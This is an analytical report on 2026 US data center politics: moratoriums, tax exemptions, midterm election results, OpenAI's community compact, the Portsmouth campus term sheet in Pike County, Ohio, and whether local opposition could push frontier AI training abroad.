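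A city's strongest tool is usually a moratorium, a temporary ban on approving or building new data centers. Greenwood (2026) describes several in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Edmond, Oklahoma, won't accept rezoning or building applications for data centers until June 30, 2027. Memphis, where xAI built its first Colossus site, passed a 135-day pause in October after an 18-month version failed on a 6–6 vote. These pauses don't affect chips that are already running.

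States can make a site cheaper or more expensive, mainly by exempting servers from sales tax. Texas's state sales tax is 6.25%. On the servers and network for one gigawatt, that comes to:

6.25% × $26 billion ≈ $1.6 billion per gigawatt

The chip owner saves that much again each time it replaces the chips. But at SynMax's estimate of cloud revenue, $1.6 billion is only about six weeks of revenue, or about seven months of profit at a 20% profit margin. A developer should therefore prefer losing the tax break to waiting a year for a permit, so the power to delay a project gives a state more leverage than the power to tax it.

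### Competition between states

A developer can ask several states for land, power and tax breaks before it commits to one. If only one state withdraws its tax break, it risks losing projects to its neighbors, which helps explain why Georgia kept its exemption for so long. A state report cited in *Where they stand* (Bunch, 2026) estimated that the exemption would cost Georgia $2.5 billion in revenue in 2026. Lawmakers from both parties started the year eager to change the rules, but no proposal passed.

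Georgia Governor Brian Kemp vetoed one attempt to suspend the state's data center tax break in 2024. He was still defending the industry in 2026, while governors from Texas to Pennsylvania were slowing it down (Bluestein 2026, *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia’s data center future*). In the first half of that year, metro Atlanta had more data center space under construction than anywhere else in the country. The tax break may not be the only reason, since developers also need power and land.

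A company's threat to build elsewhere is weaker when other states are also tightening their rules, and Texas shows how quickly a state can do so. In November 2025 its governor, Greg Abbott, called the state "the epicenter of AI development" during a visit by Google's chief executive. By the following summer he was setting conditions for data centers. OpenAI (2026) responded with a letter promising to pay for the infrastructure its projects need, support new power plants, use little water and share information about its electricity and water use. OpenAI did not threaten to build elsewhere in the letter. It already had a large site at Abilene and plans for more in the state, so it had good reason to accept the conditions.

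Even after the conditions were accepted, Abbott told the state's environmental agency in September not to issue permits for any data center project until the grid operator and the state water board had audited it.

Competition also stops working when candidates from both parties think restrictions win votes. By early August, every candidate for governor of Ohio had proposed some form of moratorium (Trau, 2026, *All candidates for Ohio governor have this in common*). In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a moratorium, then came out in favor after his Republican opponent attacked him over it.

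### The November 2026 elections

As of November 4, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026, and they chose the more restrictive option in 46, according to the elections website Ballotpedia. In some places they approved new restrictions, and in others they rejected proposals that would have encouraged building. Most of the votes took place on November 3, the day of the midterm elections, and the rest earlier in the year.

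In Ohio, a citizens' group called Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments restricting large data centers in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

A score of 46 out of 47 overstates how much land is now closed to data centers, because opponents are most likely to get a measure on the ballot where they are already strong, and some of the places that voted had no project to stop. Still, an August survey of 1,200 registered voters in Texas also found more opposition than support, with 57% opposing a data center in their own community and 30% supporting one.

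The elections for governor matter more to the largest sites, because a state can delay many projects at once. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, counted 12 supporters of bans or moratoriums (35%) among the 34 governors elected in races that the Associated Press had called. Another 20 supported stronger regulation but not a ban or moratorium, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The races in Kansas and Alaska were still undecided, and the leading candidates in both had called for moratoriums. If both won, the share would be 14 of 36, or 39%.

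Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three of the most important states for frontier sites. Data centers were probably not the main reason, since most voters didn't rank them among their top issues, but candidates had often tied them to the cost of living, which was a top issue. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on those ads by more than three to one.

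### Texas, Georgia and Ohio since the vote

Texas has the most to lose or gain, because about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is there. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on new permits. Abbott's halt ends for each company once it completes its audits, but hers would last until the legislature passed new protections. According to *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026), she wants lawmakers to make developers hire union labor, give up secrecy agreements and prove that households won't pay more for power or water. She also wants Texas to scrap its subsidies and give communities a say in whether a data center is built.

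The Texas legislature meets for 140 days every other year, and its next session starts in January 2027. If it passes nothing by the end of May, Hinojosa will have to call a special session, drop the moratorium or keep it for much longer than most developers have planned for.

**Georgia**'s governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, also campaigned on a construction moratorium. When she described her plans to legislators on December 6, she said she would sign an order pausing tax incentives and ask lawmakers to repeal the sales tax exemption. She did not mention the moratorium, though her aides say she is still committed to it. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland doubts that a governor could impose a statewide one by executive action alone, according to Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test*. Local governments hold much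 of the zoning power, and developers with approvals and signed tax deals could resist. Repealing the exemption won't be easy either. Republicans still control the state Senate, and they have blocked attempts to pause the incentives for two years, as Hansen (2026) reports in *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?*

The bigger change may come from the Georgia Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's largest utility, Georgia Power. Democrats now hold three of its five seats, their first majority in 30 years, and plan to challenge Georgia Power's gas plants for data centers, according to Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas*.

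In August a problem with the utility delayed OpenAI's plans for a $20 billion site near the Georgia coast that would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta, as Skibell (2026) reported in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*. State regulators approved a massive OpenAI facility in Georgia, and Senator Raphael Warnock responded by calling for a statewide data center moratorium, according to CBS News' *Sen. Warnock calls for statewide data center moratorium*.

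**Ohio** elected as governor Amy Acton, a Democrat who wants a moratorium on new data centers, with exceptions for projects that meet certain conditions (Ingles, 2026, *Ohio governor candidate Amy Acton urges conditional moratorium on new data centers*). The outgoing Republican governor, Mike DeWine, paused the state's data center tax exemptions in June and has left her to decide their future. The largest AI campus planned in the United States is also in Ohio.

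None of the three new governors has taken office, so the only evidence so far is their statements. Bottoms has moved toward taxes. Crowley, who won in Wisconsin, told the Associated Press two days after the vote that he was discussing disclosure rules, community consent and protection for electricity customers. These statements suggest that many of the promised bans will become conditions, which large developers can usually afford to meet.

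### OpenAI's community compact

On November 5, OpenAI published its own conditions in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. The document introduced a National Community Compact, a set of commitments to the places where the company builds, and proposed laws that would bind the whole industry. OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure, protect local resources, create jobs and report on the effects of its sites. The company says it was working on the compact before the election, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*. This is believable because its August letter to Abbott offered much the same.

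OpenAI's promise to pay for power covers future campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). But OpenAI rents nearly all its computing. Taken literally, the pledge would not cover the Ohio campus, where another company will own the buildings. OpenAI and that company have made a separate promise there.

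The proposed laws could also help OpenAI. Its competitors would have to meet the same costs, and a governor who had promised to act could sign these laws instead of a ban.

### The Portsmouth campus

The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, near Piketon in southern Ohio, enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons and power plants for decades. The Department of Energy is still cleaning it up. In March 2026 the department announced plans for a data center at the site, and OpenAI leased the data center in August. SoftBank's SB Energy will build, own and operate it.

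OpenAI (2026) puts its share at about 8 gigawatts of IT power. The 10 gigawatts often reported in the news refers to the power supply. Eight gigawatts is more than six times Colossus 2's current capacity and half the combined capacity of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory. OpenAI says it wants the capacity for frontier training as well as for its products.

The project's first 800 MW should be available in 2028, largely over the utility AEP's existing lines, so the developer avoids some of the usual wait for a grid connection. The rest, due by 2032, needs new gas plants and transmission lines. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on lines.

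| Party | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Cleaned-up land at the old plant | A private builder for the site, and progress on the administration's goal of beating China in AI |
| SB Energy | Construction, grid upgrades, $40 million for the community, up to $1.5 billion in place of property taxes | 20 years of rent, $1.5 billion of investment from Nvidia, a 15-year tax exemption |
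| OpenAI | Rent, $40 million for the community, up to $84 million of AI credits for Ohio students | About 8 GW of IT power |
| Pike County and its schools | The property tax exemption | The payments above, and about 2,500 permanent jobs |

OpenAI's announcement mentions no price for the federal land and no share of the computing for the government. The department seems to want the project more than rent or computing. It has done something similar in Kentucky, where it chose the investment firm Brookfield to build a $100 billion data center complex at the old Paducah enrichment plant, according to *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright says such projects will help the United States win "the A.I. race".

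The county's side of the deal is in a term sheet that Pike County (2026) published for comment. Each of up to 17 data center buildings would be free of property tax for 15 years. In return, the company would pay $120 million in installments by September 2029, whether or not any building was running, and then about $5.4 million a year for each operating building:

$120 million + (17 buildings × 15 years × $5.41 million) ≈ $1.5 billion

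Pike County has about 27,000 residents, so the $1.5 billion comes to roughly $55,000 each, spread over many years and shared with schools and other local bodies. It is only half a percent of the roughly $304 billion that eight gigawatts would cost at Epoch AI's prices. Each building would have about 470 MW and, at SynMax's rate, would earn enough in about seven hours to cover its annual payment to the county.

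An ordinary property tax might have raised more. Each building would cost about $5.6 billion without its servers and network, and a 1% tax on that full amount would raise $56 million a year, ten times the agreed payment. This comparison overstates the county's loss, because much of the $5.6 billion would pay for equipment that may not count as taxable property. The exemption also doesn't cover the power plant and transmission lines next to the campus, so the county could still collect a lot of tax on those.

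The county would also receive less if the project shrinks. If OpenAI's needs changed and SB Energy stopped after two buildings, the payments would fall to about $282 million. According to Deutscher, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops the lease and no other tenant appears, and to make up as much as $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site for less than its value. Nobody has offered the county a similar guarantee for its annual payments.

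The term sheet would settle the tax terms before SB Energy has spent most of its money, which protects the company from the kind of renegotiation that mining companies have faced abroad. The county therefore probably has the most bargaining power now, before it signs a binding agreement. Even so, the commissioners approved the non-binding term sheet on November 18, a few hours after officials finished it at 1:30 a.m. (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). Six days later, residents packed a meeting and spoke for more than three hours about their land, health and homes (Salley, 2026, *Do our lives not matter?*). Talks over the public benefits were still going on at the end of November.

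Ohio still has authority over the project even though it uses federal land. Part of the campus is on private land, and the developers have applied to the state's environmental agency for permits. Acton could slow those permits or the power lines. SB Energy has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades, and the cooling system will reuse its water. Both should make it easier for her to treat Portsmouth as an exception to a moratorium.

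### What Washington could demand

Export licenses, Washington's main source of leverage abroad, don't apply to chips that stay in the United States. The Department of Energy can set conditions at its Portsmouth site in Ohio because it owns the land, but a developer on private land in a friendly state needs much less from Washington. The administration also normally wants these companies to build quickly, which makes it generous with them and weakens its bargaining position.

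An emergency would change this. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has let presidents require companies to put government orders first, and officials invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. The federal government could use such a power to move one project ahead of others in line for turbines and transformers. In a more extreme case, it could try to pool the industry's chips in one national project.

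Berg and Ho (2025) estimated the size of such a project for Epoch AI in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* They assumed that the country would spend as large a share of its economy as it did on the Apollo program at its peak, about $244 billion a year. By the end of 2027 the project could have 27 million H100-equivalents. If they ran for 100 days at 40% of peak speed:

27 million × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10^29 operations

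That is nearly 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4. Most of the gain would come from chips that American companies were going to buy anyway. Pooling them would give the project four to five times as much computing as the largest project run by a single company.

The estimate of 27 million chips has held up well. If MUFG's figure for the US share is right, about 24 million of the world's 32 million H100-equivalents were already in the United States in September 2026.

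The power estimate is harder to accept. Berg and Ho calculated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts at a single site, which they thought planned gas plants could supply. But they assumed the chips would be only 40% busy, and the power supply has to cover peak demand. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 gigawatts, although newer chips would need less. No site in the country will have even 7.4 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and Portsmouth won't open until 2028. A national project on that schedule would have to connect many existing campuses by fiber.

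Berg and Ho also think the act would let Washington requisition electricity from nearby power plants, but this is doubtful because Congress let the act's original requisition powers lapse in 1953. Other difficulties Berg and Ho name are that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips and that developers need time for experiments before such a large run.

Even a smaller version would give Washington more control than it could have over a site in Abu Dhabi, because no host government could refuse entry. A developer with all its computing in the United States therefore faces little federal pressure most of the time but could face much more in a crisis. It can't easily escape that pressure by moving its chips to the Gulf, because it would need a license.

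### Whether opposition will push frontier training abroad

Local opposition will probably slow American data center construction. After the midterm elections, tech analysts told CBS News that the Democratic victories for governor were likely to slow it (*Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*). But for frontier training to leave the country, companies would also have to find it easier to build elsewhere, and there is only weak evidence that they would.

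Foreign sites are too small to replace the capacity a large US state could block. US AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by 2030. If a quarter of that were in Texas and a moratorium stopped all of it, developers would have to find 25 gigawatts elsewhere, five times the capacity of the whole campus planned for Abu Dhabi.

OpenAI's choices also support this. It signed the Portsmouth lease on August 17, when every candidate for governor of Ohio was already proposing some form of moratorium, and in September it still had not signed its lease in Abu Dhabi. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, told the Associated Press that moratoriums could cost communities tax revenue and payments from technology companies, but in the published interview he did not mention projects moving abroad.

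Moving within the country is much easier. Of the 34 newly elected governors in Data Center Watch's count, 22 did not support a ban, and the federal government is offering land. Most moratoriums also do not apply to existing sites. A developer with its own fiber can spread a training run over several campuses, so it could combine the sites it already has with new ones in states that want them.

The argument for leaving the United States is stronger for 2030 than for 2027. By 2030 a single training run could need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and developers would have to start building most of that capacity in the next two or three years. If Texas kept its moratorium through 2028 and several other large states copied it, companies might run short of American sites. Even then, they would probably first move the computing that serves foreign users, which can run at smaller sites close to existing foreign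 power supplies.
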